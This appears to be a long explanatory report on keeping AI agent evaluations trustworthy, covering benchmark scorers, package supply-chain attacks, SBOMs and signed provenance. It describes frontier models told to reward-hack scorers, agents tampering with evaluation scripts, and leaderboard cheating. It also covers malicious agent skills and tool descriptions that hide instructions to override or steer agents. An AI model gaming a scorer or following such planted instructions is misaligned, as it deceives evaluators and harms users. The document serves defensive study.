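The figure of one half is not a reliable estimate for today's agents. Both models, TinyLlama and a small version of Qwen, were far behind the frontier. The rate was the same for both, so it may reflect how the researchers built the agents more than any tendency of the models. The researchers also counted any change to the evaluation script as an attempt, whatever its purpose. The more useful result is that protecting either the scorer or the test data does not protect the other, so an evaluation team has to check each separately.

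### Repairing scorers automatically

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, tested how many existing scorers an agent can fool. They gave three frontier models 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks and told them to pass without solving the task. The models could not see the scorers' code, but they succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. A language model decided which passes were hacks. The researchers checked the first 49 flagged tasks by hand and found no false positives.

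The method for repairing the scorers runs three AI agents in a loop. A hacker tries to fool the scorer, a fixer changes the scorer to block whatever worked, and a solver attempts the task without cheating to check that the scorer still accepts real solutions. The loop repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out. Fixers working on different tasks share their repairs, because many tasks use the same scoring code.

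The researchers ran the loop on Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly weak model, and then had stronger models attack the repaired scorers. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Benchmark and attack | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| **KernelBench**, Gemini 3.1 Pro using published exploits | 62% | 0% |
| **KernelBench**, Gemini 3.1 Pro without hints | 76% | 0% |
| **KernelBench**, Claude Opus 4.7 without hints | 61% | 0% |
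| **Terminal-Bench** (77 tasks), Gemini 3.1 Pro using published exploits | 50% | 39% |
| **Terminal-Bench** (77 tasks), Gemini 3.1 Pro without hints | 39% | 17% |

KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast GPU code, was easier to harden. The tasks the researchers hardened there all share one scorer, so one good repair protects them all. Terminal-Bench tasks vary much more, and some cannot be fixed in the scorer because honest work and a shortcut leave the container in the same state.

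The repairs also caused scorers to reject honest work. On Terminal-Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%. On KernelBench, the scorer began to reject every honest solution from the stronger models. It still passed the fixed reference solutions, one per task, that the researchers had used in place of the solver to save time. One fixer noticed and corrected the mistake, but the next round of sharing brought the faulty repair back from other tasks. The researchers then added a separate correction step, which raised the pass rate for honest solutions to 92–98%.

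A faulty change to shared scoring code made scores wrong across tasks, and the routine check missed it. The error was accidental, and the researchers found it themselves. But in a test for dangerous abilities, a scorer that marks every attempt as a failure would make any model look safe.

### When the submitter tampers

Zhong and colleagues distinguish reward hacking, where an agent exploits the scorer with only the access a normal test gives it, from developer-assisted cheating, where the developer deliberately supplies answers or privileged information. A stricter scorer does not prevent developer-assisted cheating, and they argue that a developer who controls the harness can bypass any defence written into its code. They regard this kind of cheating as a problem of designing the rules and incentives for submissions, and their method does not try to solve it.

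The argument is convincing for any test that submitters run on their own machines. A check written in code protects a result only if someone other than the submitter can confirm that the check ran unchanged.

Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes some real cases. OpenBlock changed the time limits in one submission for its agent OB-1, and also stored encrypted solutions inside the agent's program. Terminal-Bench removed the agent from the leaderboard, and the company apologised. QuantFlow's agent Pilot uploaded each task's test files during set-up, which QuantFlow called an accident. ForgeCode's agent downloaded solutions from the internet in several runs and put them into its own instructions, and Terminal-Bench set those scores to zero.

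The motives in these cases are hard to determine. OpenBlock said it had not known that changing the time limits was cheating, and QuantFlow's explanation may be true. The leaderboard would have misled its readers either way. Terminal-Bench now requires full records of all passing runs and has an AI judge check them for reward hacking. This makes cheating harder, but the records still come from the submitter.

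### Security flaws in evaluation software

Evaluation software can also contain ordinary security flaws, which could let an attacker in without a poisoned package. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a Python library for testing how well models withstand deliberately misleading inputs. NVD's *CVE-2026-31228* (2026) describes a flaw in versions up to 1.20.1, in which one evaluation function runs some of its settings as code. Anyone who can choose those settings can take complete control of the machine that runs the evaluation. INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10 in its own entry, *CVE-2026-31228* (2026).

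Debian's *CVE-2026-31230* describes a similar flaw in another of the toolbox's evaluation scripts. Both flaws are in the part of the toolbox that works with Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs on computer clusters. Teams that use the toolbox without Kubeflow may never run the affected code.

The other published flaw is in verl, ByteDance's library for training language models through reinforcement learning. OSV's *verl's math_equal() Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution via Unsafe eval()* (2026) locates it in the function that checks whether two mathematical answers are equal. In versions up to 0.7.1, that function could run code in the text it was comparing. Because a grader has to read the model's answer, code in that answer might run in the program that scores it. According to OSV, an exploit is public and the vendor did not respond to the report.

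The flaw in verl seems much less dangerous than those in the toolbox. OSV describes it as difficult to exploit, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-6878* (2026) rates it 2.9 (low) on the newest severity scale and 5.6 (medium) on an older one. These ratings measure general damage to a computer system, not how much a wrong grade would matter to someone relying on the score.

Someone who can change an evaluation's settings could use the toolbox flaws, and an agent being tested could in principle use the verl flaw. An attacker who compromises a package doesn't need these flaws, because their code is already running. The entries contain no reports of anyone using the flaws to change a result.

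### What can be inferred about a package attacker

The studies show that a score depends on much more than the scorer. A leaked answer or a wrong score in the log makes the result false whether an agent or a package caused it, so the stages in the table above are a reasonable list of places to protect against poisoned packages. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also includes contaminated evaluation scripts among the supply-chain risks of language-model systems.

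The defences are less effective against a poisoned package, because most of them assume that the harness has not been compromised. BenchShield treats the agent as untrusted but trusts the host machine, the operating system and its own components. A poisoned package in the harness would be on the trusted side, where it could affect the evidence BenchShield uses for its verdict. Running the scorer in a separate environment keeps the agent out, but that environment installs its own packages, which may include the poisoned one.

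RewardHackingAgents has the same limitation. A clean copy of the evaluation script guarantees that the agent has not edited it, but the script still relies on packages that the copy does not include. Atinafu and Cohen leave the integrity of dependencies to future work.

The closest evidence comes from the hacker-fixer study, where all eight published exploits that Zhong and colleagues tried on Terminal-Bench interfered with the test's dependencies or environment. After the repairs, 39% of those attempts still succeeded. Software around the scorer is evidently hard to defend from within the scorer. But an agent inside a container made these attempts, working on a task it could see. A package attacker has to write code in advance, often without knowing which tests it will encounter, but that code may run with much wider access.

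None of the percentages in these studies can be used to estimate the risk of package attacks. The 16% of tasks that models could hack reflects the quality of particular scorers, and BenchShield's 96% accuracy applies to agents that it can observe from outside. There is no comparable experiment with a poisoned dependency in the evaluation harness. An evaluation team can conclude that such an attack is possible and that defences against agents would not reliably stop it, but it cannot yet estimate how likely the attack is or how often anyone would catch it.

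### Why a falsely reassuring result is hard to notice

Unlike a crash or a stolen key, a false score has the expected format, so work continues as usual. The people it may eventually harm usually did not run the test and may never see the log.

Evaluators also have little to compare the score with. They run the test because they do not know what the model can do, so any plausible number could be right. *Benchmarks as Software* describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 that found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Correcting them raised agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed the ranking of the 19 agents. Someone who checked only whether the better agents ranked higher would not have noticed that the scores were too low. A threshold for dangerous abilities depends on the score itself, so an error of that size could put a model on the wrong side of it.

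People also look harder at results that surprise or worry them. A developer has good reason to check the transcript for mistakes if a model unexpectedly passes a test of hacking skill, but less reason if it fails, as everybody hoped.

Review rules can make a falsified safety evaluation harder to detect. Terminal-Bench asks for records of passing runs only, which suits a leaderboard, where people might fake a pass. In a test for dangerous abilities, failures are the reassuring results, and the same rule would leave them all unread. Evaluators need to keep the failed runs too, and to check a sample of them as carefully as passes.

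## Listing everything an agent or evaluation runs

When news of a poisoned package breaks, a team first needs to know whether it installed that package and when. It can find out quickly only if it already has an inventory of what its agents and evaluations run. Packages are the easiest part to list, but an evaluation's score also depends on datasets, models and plain-language instructions, which package installers don't track.

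### What belongs on the list

The team starts with direct packages, which the project's configuration file already names. Transitive packages take more work because the team has to list what each environment contains.

Build tools and security scanners, such as the scanner attackers used to steal LiteLLM's publishing token, need their own entries because they may not appear in the finished package. So do container images, since each one adds operating-system files and more packages.

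Test datasets and model files belong on the list because a change to either can alter the score even if the code stays the same. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the team has no file to hash and can record only the name and version the provider gives.

Prompts include the agent's standing instructions and the grading instructions for a judge model. Developers copy prompt files from one another much as they reuse packages, but without declaring them as dependencies. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files from 10,008 public code repositories. About 10% were exact duplicates of files in independent repositories, and 75.5% of the matching pairs were between different organisations. About 58% of the files had only one recorded version, so a flaw in a widely copied file could survive for a long time.

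A tool server is a program that offers tools to agents, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The agent reads a description of each tool to decide when to use it. Many tool servers run on somebody else's computer, so the operator can change the code or the descriptions without the user installing anything.

Agent skills are the newest kind of dependency. A skill is a folder containing an instruction file, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts and other files. *SkillProbe* (2026) traces the format to an open specification that Anthropic published in 2025. The agent loads a skill in stages, so only the parts it needs take up space in the model's input. The scripts normally run with the full access of the user who installed the skill.

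### What a software bill of materials records

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The current baseline is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency published in July with partner agencies from several other countries. For each component, it asks for:

- the name, version and producer
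- an identifier that security tools can look up
- the licence
- a hash, and the method used to compute it
- the component's relationship to the others

Nine more fields describe the SBOM itself, including who made it, which tool they used, and whether they made it before, during or after the build.

The 2021 edition asked only for top-level dependencies, while the new one includes transitive dependencies. It also tells SBOM authors to mark any missing information as either unknown or withheld. These changes make it safer for recipients to conclude that a new warning doesn't apply to them if the affected component isn't listed in the SBOM.

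That conclusion is less safe for an AI system. CISA lets authors leave out files that aren't code, which include most datasets and prompts. It also defines a dependency as a component that another needs to operate. A scanner that runs only during the build doesn't meet that definition, even if it could do a lot of damage.

Most SBOMs use one of two open formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. CISA recommends accepting any widely used format that works with existing tools, and both of these qualify.

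### What the AI extensions add

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of extra elements for AI systems. For each model, the list covers the producer, version, training methods, known limitations and a hash of the weights or model file. For each dataset, explicitly including evaluation datasets, it covers the source, processing steps and a hash. It also includes a description of how data moves through the system, including through any outside services the system calls, which would include a remote tool server.

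The document has no named element for prompts or skills. It also has no separate element for how much autonomy a system has, though one was considered and would help in judging the damage from a compromise.

The two formats can already record some of this information. SPDX has one profile, or set of fields, for AI models and another for datasets. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) presented a test version in February that added profiles for services, supply chains and operations. CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI ML BOM* covers prompt templates as well as models.

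Researchers have proposed formats for the rest. Madatha describes an SBOM for agent configuration files. Chu (2026) released a reference format for an agent bill of materials in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. A team that wants to record skills today will probably have to add its own fields or keep a separate list.

### A worked example

Suppose a team has built an evaluation called Lighthouse, which tests whether an agent clearing space on a full disk deletes files it was told to keep. The team generates an ordinary SBOM from the harness's Python environment. The table shows what that SBOM would contain.

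| Component | Role in Lighthouse | In the ordinary SBOM? | Where else to record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **beacon-harness** | Runs the test and computes scores | Yes | Not needed |
| **plaintable** | Formats results for beacon-harness, which depends on it | Yes | Not needed |
| **hullcheck** | Scans beacon-harness for flaws during the build | No | List of tools on the build platform |
| **deck-image** | Container in which the agent works | No | A separate SBOM for the image |
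| **cleanup-200** | 200 tasks, with the files to protect in each | Usually not | Dataset entry in an AI SBOM |
| **wren-weights** | Model under test, which also grades the runs | Usually not | Model entry in an AI SBOM |
| **grading-prompt** | Tells the model how to grade | Usually not | Prompt-template entry in CycloneDX |
| **ticket-search** | Remote tool server for looking up user requests | No | Data-flow entry in an AI SBOM, with a copy of the tool descriptions |
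| **disk-tidy** | Skill with instructions and a short script | Usually not | The team's own list, with a copy of the whole folder |
| **quickpress** | Package that the agent chooses to install during a run | No | Record of the individual run |

The ordinary SBOM reliably lists two of the ten components. It omits the tasks, the model and the grading instructions, and a change to any of those could alter the score without changing the SBOM.

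The AI extensions fill many of the gaps, but no list made before the run could include quickpress, because the agent had not chosen it yet. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, regard this as a basic difference between agents and ordinary software. In their example, an agent booking a business trip reads a blog post and then downloads a Python library the post recommends. Both the post and the library influence what the agent does, and nobody could have checked either in advance.

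Evaluators have an advantage over people who use agents for everyday work. They can save the container after each run and compare its contents with the original image, which would reveal quickpress. They can also block downloads during the test if the task doesn't need them.

### Why a hash proves less about a skill

For ordinary code, a hash makes a security review reusable. If a reviewer examines one version of a compression library and finds nothing wrong, anyone whose copy has the same hash has the code that the reviewer read, and it should behave in much the same way on their machine. A matching hash does not by itself show that a file is safe, since a poisoned package also has a valid hash.

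This works less well for skills and tool descriptions, because they can steer an agent through plain language. Their effect depends on how the model interprets the text, what else is in its input and which tools it can use. Xiong and Zhang (2026) point out in *After the Party* that the same skill can have different powers on different systems. A skill that did nothing harmful with last year's model may behave differently with a new one, even though its hash is the same.

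Harmful instructions are also hard for software to recognise. A request to read a password file may be suspicious in a calculator but normal in a password manager. Chu describes malicious tool servers that look legitimate to the agent but hide instructions in their tool descriptions, causing the agent to leak data. Software that scans only program code would miss those instructions.

The inventory should therefore include the full text of each skill and tool description as well as its hash. It should also record who reviewed the text and which model and permissions the team used to test it. Even an innocent edit to disk-tidy could change Lighthouse's results by changing how the agent does the task, so the team should treat a new version of a skill as a change to the test.

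### Malicious skills in public registries

Anyone can publish a skill in most public registries, and researchers have found malicious skills in every large collection they have searched. Their figures vary widely, partly because different researchers count different things. An early audit of 31,132 skills, which SkillProbe cites, found at least one security weakness in 26.1% of them, though many of those weaknesses could be honest mistakes.

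In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for deliberately harmful skills. They collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026 and searched them for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake credentials and recorded what it did. Two researchers reviewed the 762 that set off an alarm and confirmed 157 as malicious. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

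That is 0.16% of the skills, which Liu and colleagues call a lower bound. Each test lasted at most 60 seconds. When the researchers checked a sample of the unconfirmed candidates by hand, 93% contained triggers that had not activated in that time. They don't say how many of these would have done harm. If all of them were harmful, the malicious share would be about 4%, so the true figure is quite uncertain.

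Of the 632 flaws in the malicious skills, 84.2% were in the plain-language SKILL.md files and only 8.5% were in program files. Only about a third of the flaws were attempts to manipulate the agent through its instructions. Many of the others were more conventional, such as directions to download and run a program, and happened to be in the text file. Most of the malicious skills were designed for theft, but 16 were mainly designed to take control of the agent by overriding its instructions, which is closer to the kind of interference that could falsify an evaluation.

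A single campaign can quickly add many malicious skills to a registry. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes ClawHavoc, an attack on ClawHub, the main registry for the OpenClaw agent. By 5 February, investigators had linked at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. To publish a skill, the attackers needed only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old. They imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their own download counts and ratings, so users could not rely on popularity to judge whether a skill was safe.

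### Can registry scanners do the checking?

Some registries now scan skills before or after publication. *MalSkills* (2026) reports finding 400 malicious skills in seven registries, all confirmed by manual review. Of these, 262 were in three registries that said they already ran security checks. The platforms had not yet confirmed the reports.

Xiong and Zhang compared the verdicts of ClawHub's three scanners. In June 2026 the registry had 65,175 skills, and all three scanners had given a usable verdict on 61,990 of them. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of those 61,990 skills, but all three flagged only 446. The scanners disagreed on the other 23,702, or 38% of the skills with three usable verdicts.

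To find out which scanners were right, two reviewers judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner, which used a language model, caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention, and the worst caught 22%. The reviewers also had concerns about roughly a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged. Those concerns included privacy and financial risks as well as malice, so the share of malicious skills may be lower. The 180 skills came from only 276 whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive, so they may not represent the whole registry.

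Users can't rely much on other people's opinions either. About 78% of the skills on ClawHub had no stars and no comments. Publishers often have little track record. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) sampled 6,309 listings from two marketplaces, and the median publisher had one listing in the sample.

A registry's approval is therefore weak evidence that a skill is safe. Most evaluations probably need only a few skills, so a person can read each one in full before adding it to the inventory. That won't catch everything, but it is realistic for five skills, unlike for 400 packages.

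### Making the inventory useful

Many engineers object that organisations produce SBOMs to satisfy a customer or regulator and then never open them. CISA and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group partly agree. CISA describes an SBOM on its own as just data, and the G7 group warns that an AI SBOM does not improve security enough unless it feeds into other tools, such as vulnerability scanners and security alerts.

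An SBOM also can't reveal an attack that nobody has discovered yet. One made on the day of the 2026 LiteLLM attack would have listed the poisoned version as an ordinary component, with the correct name and a valid hash.

When a warning about a package comes out, a team can search its list for the affected version, but only if the list records what was actually installed. An SBOM made from the source code may show that any recent version of LiteLLM was acceptable without showing which one a particular run used. Evaluators should make a new list for every run, or for every environment that several runs share without changes, and store it with the logs so they can tell which scores and machines need checking.

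Comparing a list with the previous day's can sometimes reveal a problem earlier, and would have shown the extra dependency in the poisoned Mastra packages. Somebody still has to review the differences, ideally before the new version reaches a machine with valuable keys. Reviewing is easier if the comparison reports only new components and new publishers, which are otherwise hard to spot among routine version changes.

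The program that makes the SBOM should run outside the environment being listed, because a poisoned package there could alter the result. A signature on the SBOM proves who signed it and that nobody has changed it since, but CISA notes that completeness and accuracy need separate checks. For Lighthouse, the team could scan the saved container from another machine and compare the result with the SBOM.

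Teams should also keep their own copies of anything they might need to examine later. ClawHub's public archive of skill files became inaccessible while Xiong and Zhang were studying it, and they could continue only because they had made a copy in March. If disk-tidy became inaccessible too, a hash in the inventory could confirm that a surviving copy was genuine, but the team could not recover the instructions its agent had followed from the hash alone.

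## Checking who built a package, and what that proves

An inventory shows which version of a package a team installed, but not whether the project's own developers made it. PyPI and npm now offer signed records of where a file came from. A user who checks these records carefully can detect many files that an attacker uploaded with a stolen password. The records help much less when the attacker gets code into the project's real build, as happened to the JavaScript project TanStack in May 2026.

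### From a hash to a signed statement

Suppose the team behind Lighthouse, the example evaluation in the previous section, wants to install a new release of beacon-harness. A matching hash shows only that the team received the same file that is on the registry, not who uploaded it.

A digital signature adds evidence of who signed a file. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. Signatures are only reliable if users can find out which public key really belongs to the developers, and if the developers protect the private key for years, because anyone who copies it can sign files as them.

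Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, avoids long-lived keys. If beacon-harness used it, a release would go like this:

1. The build platform issues an identity token, a short signed statement of which repository and workflow is running. (A workflow is a file of instructions for an automated process.)
2. The build creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore.
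3. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to that workflow. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
4. The build signs its statement about the file and throws the private key away.
5. Sigstore enters the signature and the time in a public log.

The certificate has expired by the time anyone installs the package, so the user relies on the log to show that the package was signed while the certificate was valid. Nobody can change or delete a log entry unnoticed. The developers can also check the log for unfamiliar signatures in their project's name.

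The signed statement is an attestation, a claim about software that others can verify. For a package, it usually lists the file's hash, the source repository, the exact version of the source code and the workflow that ran.

### Trusted publishing and the registries' attestations

Trusted publishing uses the same kind of identity token to authorize uploads. The maintainer first tells the registry which process may publish the package. For GitHub, the maintainer names the owner, repository, workflow file and environment (a named group of settings on GitHub), according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). When the workflow runs, the registry checks its token and, if the details match, issues a short-lived publishing credential.

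npm creates a provenance attestation automatically for packages that use trusted publishing, unless the source repository is private. PyPI accepts attestations only with trusted publishing, and it checks that they match the publisher the maintainer registered.

npm's attestation describes the build, while PyPI's standard attestation shows which workflow published the file. That workflow may have received the finished file from an earlier stage.

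Older ways of uploading can still work after a project adopts trusted publishing. Mastra normally published automatically, but its attackers could still upload by hand. A project that moves to trusted publishing should also revoke its old tokens and block manual uploads.

### What the SLSA levels add

An attestation is only as reliable as the build platform behind it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry standard for grading that reliability. Version 1.2 has three levels for builds.

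| Build level | What it requires | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | The build produces a provenance record | Helps to find mistakes, but is easy to forge |
| **2** | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | Makes it hard to pass off a file from elsewhere as the project's own |
| **3** | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing secrets away from the code being built | Stops one build from tampering with another, and stops code inside a build from forging the record |

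At level 2, users still have to trust every developer who can influence the build. At level 3 they trust the platform instead.

Version 1.2 also added a source track, which covers what happens to the code before the build. It has four levels. Level 1 requires ordinary version control, level 2 a reliable history of changes, level 3 technical rules that the hosting service enforces continuously, and level 4 a second person to review each change. A source attestation can record who made a change, who reviewed it and which protections were active.

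SLSA does not measure code quality, and it offers little protection against developers who deliberately publish malicious software. A package's SLSA level covers only that package. Inspect could reach build level 3 while some of its 41 required dependencies had no provenance, so a team has to check each dependency separately.

### What a user has to compare

Anyone can build a package in their own repository and get a valid attestation for it, so a check that accepts any valid attestation would accept an attacker's. The Lighthouse team needs to decide in advance what a genuine release of beacon-harness looks like and compare each new release with that description.

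| Check | Expected for beacon-harness | What a mismatch may mean |
|---|---|---|
| **File** | The attestation contains the hash of the downloaded file | The attestation belongs to another file |
| **Source** | The project's own repository | Someone built the package from a copy |
| **Branch or tag** | A release tag on the main branch | The build used unreviewed code |
| **Process** | The project's usual release workflow | Another workflow published the package |
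| **Builder** | GitHub's own machines, at a known SLSA level | The build ran somewhere less secure |
| **History** | An attestation, because earlier releases had one | Someone uploaded the file by another route |

The expected values can come from the project's documentation or from a release the team already trusts, and they belong in the inventory beside the package's name and hash. A mismatch is a reason to stop the update until a person has found the explanation, but it doesn't prove an attack, since projects sometimes move to a new repository or rename a workflow. A standard installation doesn't compare these values, so the team needs a separate tool.

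An attack on Red Hat shows why the table includes the branch. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) describes how a credential-stealing worm got into more than 30 of the company's npm packages. npm accepted the packages through trusted publishing, and all had valid provenance. The attackers published from a temporary branch without touching the protected main branch. npm allowed this because its settings specified a workflow file but not the branch the file had to be on.

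The attestations correctly recorded the temporary branch, but nobody checked. A user who accepted only packages built from the main branch could have rejected these. Maintainers can also reduce the risk by restricting a GitHub environment to particular branches and configuring npm to require that environment for publishing.

### Uploads made outside the release process

Most of the attacks on agent software described earlier bypassed the project's normal release process. A strict check could in principle have caught the malicious packages, but only if users had genuine attestations to compare them with.

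LiteLLM's users almost certainly had no attestations to check, because the project was uploading to PyPI with a stored token in March. The malicious releases lacked attestations, as the genuine ones would have. A rule requiring them would have blocked LiteLLM altogether, keeping users safe without helping them tell good versions from bad.

*LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) points out that neither malicious version had a matching tag or release in LiteLLM's GitHub repository, which was another warning sign. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) reports the same of mistralai 2.4.6, a poisoned version of the Python package for calling Mistral AI's models. An attacker uploaded it to PyPI when the newest genuine release was 2.4.5. SafeDep also found that the malicious version of Guardrails AI had not gone through the project's release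 workflow. It could not establish how the attacker got permission to publish either package.

A missing tag is worth investigating, but an existing tag proves little, because anyone with write access to the repository can create one. An attestation is stronger evidence because it links the source to a specific file.

The published analyses of the agent-framework attack do not say whether genuine versions had attestations. If genuine versions did, a missing or unfamiliar attestation on a malicious one would have been another warning.

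The Mastra attack is the best evidence that comparing publishing records works, because its unusual manual upload exposed it. A later npm campaign left similar signs. According to Endor Labs' *npm malware compromises keyv and cacheable with 500m weekly downloads*, it spread to other maintainers' packages mostly through stolen tokens, and those uploads usually had no provenance. Users could have noticed the missing provenance in any package that normally had it. Endor Labs had confirmed 1,136 malicious versions of 384 packages at the time of publication, and the count was still rising.

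Requiring an attestation from every package isn't yet practical, because most uploads to PyPI in 2025 did not use trusted publishing and so could not have had one. A more realistic rule is to refuse a release without an attestation if the project's earlier releases had one, and to examine the remaining packages in other ways.

### TanStack's real build published the malware

TanStack makes JavaScript packages for building web applications. One of them, react-router, has more than 3 million downloads a week. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, two per package.

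All 84 had valid attestations. These listed TanStack's real repository, its normal release workflow and its main branch, so they would have passed every check in the table above. The attestations were accurate, because the malicious code had run inside a real TanStack release build and published the packages from there.

#### The three weaknesses

The project's founder, Tanner Linsley, published an account the same day, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces. It identifies three weaknesses:

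- **Unsafe handling of outside contributions.** An automated check ran code from a stranger's proposed change before anyone had reviewed it, in a setting meant for trusted code.
- **A shared cache.** A cache stores files to make later builds faster. TanStack's automated check and its release workflow used the same one, so the stranger's code could leave files for a release to pick up.
- **An exposed identity token.** Code running during a release could obtain the token that proved the workflow's identity to npm.

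The attack needed all three. According to Linsley, the attacker did not steal any npm tokens. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45321* adds that the release workflow was not modified. A review of that workflow's history would have found nothing wrong.

The poisoned files stayed in the cache for almost eight hours. Shortly after 19:15, a maintainer accepted two unrelated changes, and each one started a release. The malicious code broke the project's tests, so both releases failed and skipped their normal publishing step. The attacker's code published the packages anyway, using the release's identity token.

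Code can have an address in a project's GitHub repository even if the maintainers never accepted it, because GitHub can show code from a fork, a copy of the repository that someone else controls, under the original project's address. Some of the malicious code in the TanStack attack came from the attacker's fork but had an address in the real repository. Partly for that reason, SafeDep at first concluded that the attacker must have had write access to the repository and stolen npm tokens. Linsley's account contradicts this conclusion and is more reliable because he had the build logs.

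#### How people found it

TanStack had no alert of its own, and Linsley writes in his summary that an outside researcher detected the packages within 20 minutes. In his timeline, though, the first public report came at about 19:50, half an hour after the first upload. He also credits two different people with the discovery.

InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that TanStack acknowledged the attack could have gone unnoticed for much longer if the malware had not caused tests to fail. The quick discovery was therefore partly due to the attacker's carelessness.

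The attack belonged to the same worm campaign as the Guardrails AI release. SafeDep counted 404 malicious versions in the campaign, across more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. The packages included Mistral AI's and 65 from UiPath, which makes tools for automating office work and building agents. Linsley did not know how many people had downloaded the TanStack versions.

### Did SLSA level 3 fail?

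Several reports said the malicious TanStack packages had valid attestations at SLSA build level 3. If that were right, the attack would have defeated the standard's highest build level.

SLSA rejected this description in a reply about the attack. The signatures were valid, but npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2. Level 3 requires the build platform to stop one build from planting files in another's cache or otherwise affecting a later build, and to keep its signing secrets out of reach of the code being built. TanStack's build met none of these requirements, and SLSA argues that a platform meeting them would have blocked this route.

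The reply is right about the levels. Planting files in a shared cache is a threat that level 3 explicitly addresses, so the packages' attestations could not have shown that the build met that level. To tell which level a build met, users need to know how the platform that produced the provenance record works, because a valid signature on the record does not show this by itself.

The reply also acknowledges that valid provenance did not protect TanStack's users, and that a check for the expected builder would have passed. The attack began with unsafe handling of outside contributions, which SLSA does not cover. Once an attacker's code runs inside a trusted build, no rule about the attestation can repair the damage, because the attestation is accurate.

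Level 3 is also harder to reach than the reply might suggest. To reach it on GitHub, developers have to run their builds through a shared workflow that somebody else controls, so users have to trust whoever maintains it. Most people who install npm packages can't choose the builder and have to accept the level 2 provenance that npm provides.

Even level 3 would not stop every attack from inside a build. If a project's build uses a poisoned dependency, an isolated platform will still package the poisoned code and sign an accurate record of the build. The source track might have exposed the Red Hat attack, because code on a temporary branch would probably have lacked the required reviews. It would have been less useful against the TanStack attack, because both releases started from changes that a maintainer had properly accepted.

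SLSA also recommends an alert for packages published during a build that ends in failure. Both builds in this attack failed, and packages appeared on npm while they were running, so the alert would have gone off within minutes. According to the reply, this could have shortened the exposure by hours, which seems optimistic, since outsiders reported the packages after about half an hour. Much of the remaining delay came from npm's rules, which let TanStack withdraw almost none of the affected packages itself.

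### What GitHub and TanStack changed

Two changes to GitHub in June made this kind of attack harder. One was a new version of GitHub's standard tool for fetching source code, released on 18 June, which refuses common forms of the unsafe pattern that let the stranger's code run at TanStack (GitHub, 2026). Attackers had already exploited the same pattern in several other supply-chain attacks.

The other change, eight days later, restricted which workflows can write to the cache. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), every workflow could previously do so. Now a workflow that an outsider can start can read the main branch's cache but not add to it. Workflows that only trusted people or a schedule can start keep full access.

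This closes the direct route into TanStack's cache but leaves some gaps. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* points out that a trusted workflow can still write harmful files if an outsider can influence what it processes. GitHub's announcement does not mention Enterprise Server, the version that organisations run on their own machines. The audit log records when someone deletes a cache entry through GitHub's programming interface but has no documented record of who created one, so investigators would have to infer this from the timing of other events.

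The change also doesn't keep the identity token away from code that runs during a release, so an attacker who gets into the build by another route, such as a poisoned dependency, may still be able to publish. A project can reduce this risk by building and testing the code in a separate stage from the one that has permission to publish, and by running as little other code as possible in the publishing stage.

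TanStack went further than GitHub's new defaults. heise's *After cyberattacks* reports that it removed the unsafe trigger, turned off its build caches and pinned every outside component in its workflows to an exact version. It also planned to scan proposed changes for insecure workflow settings. Turning off the caches slows releases, but that matters little for a project that publishes a few times a day at most.

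Malicious packages with valid provenance are still appearing. In September, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* that the security company CloudSEK had linked another campaign to a compromised npm package with a valid trusted-publishing record.

### A flaw in npm's trusted publishing

In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in how npm decided which repository to trust. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, explains that npm recorded a repository by its name and its owner's name. GitHub also gives each repository a number that stays the same if the name changes, but npm did not check it. When a maintainer renamed or deleted a repository, somebody else could claim the old name and gain the right to publish the package.

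The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that the flaw affected only repositories that had not yet published the package to npm, because the first successful release tied the package to the permanent number. The typical victim would have been a project that set up trusted publishing and then moved before using it.

Bloom Security counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. That averages several hundred downloads per package, so most were obscure, though an obscure package can still be a dependency of something important. The researchers demonstrated the attack on their own package and don't know whether anyone had used it against a real project.

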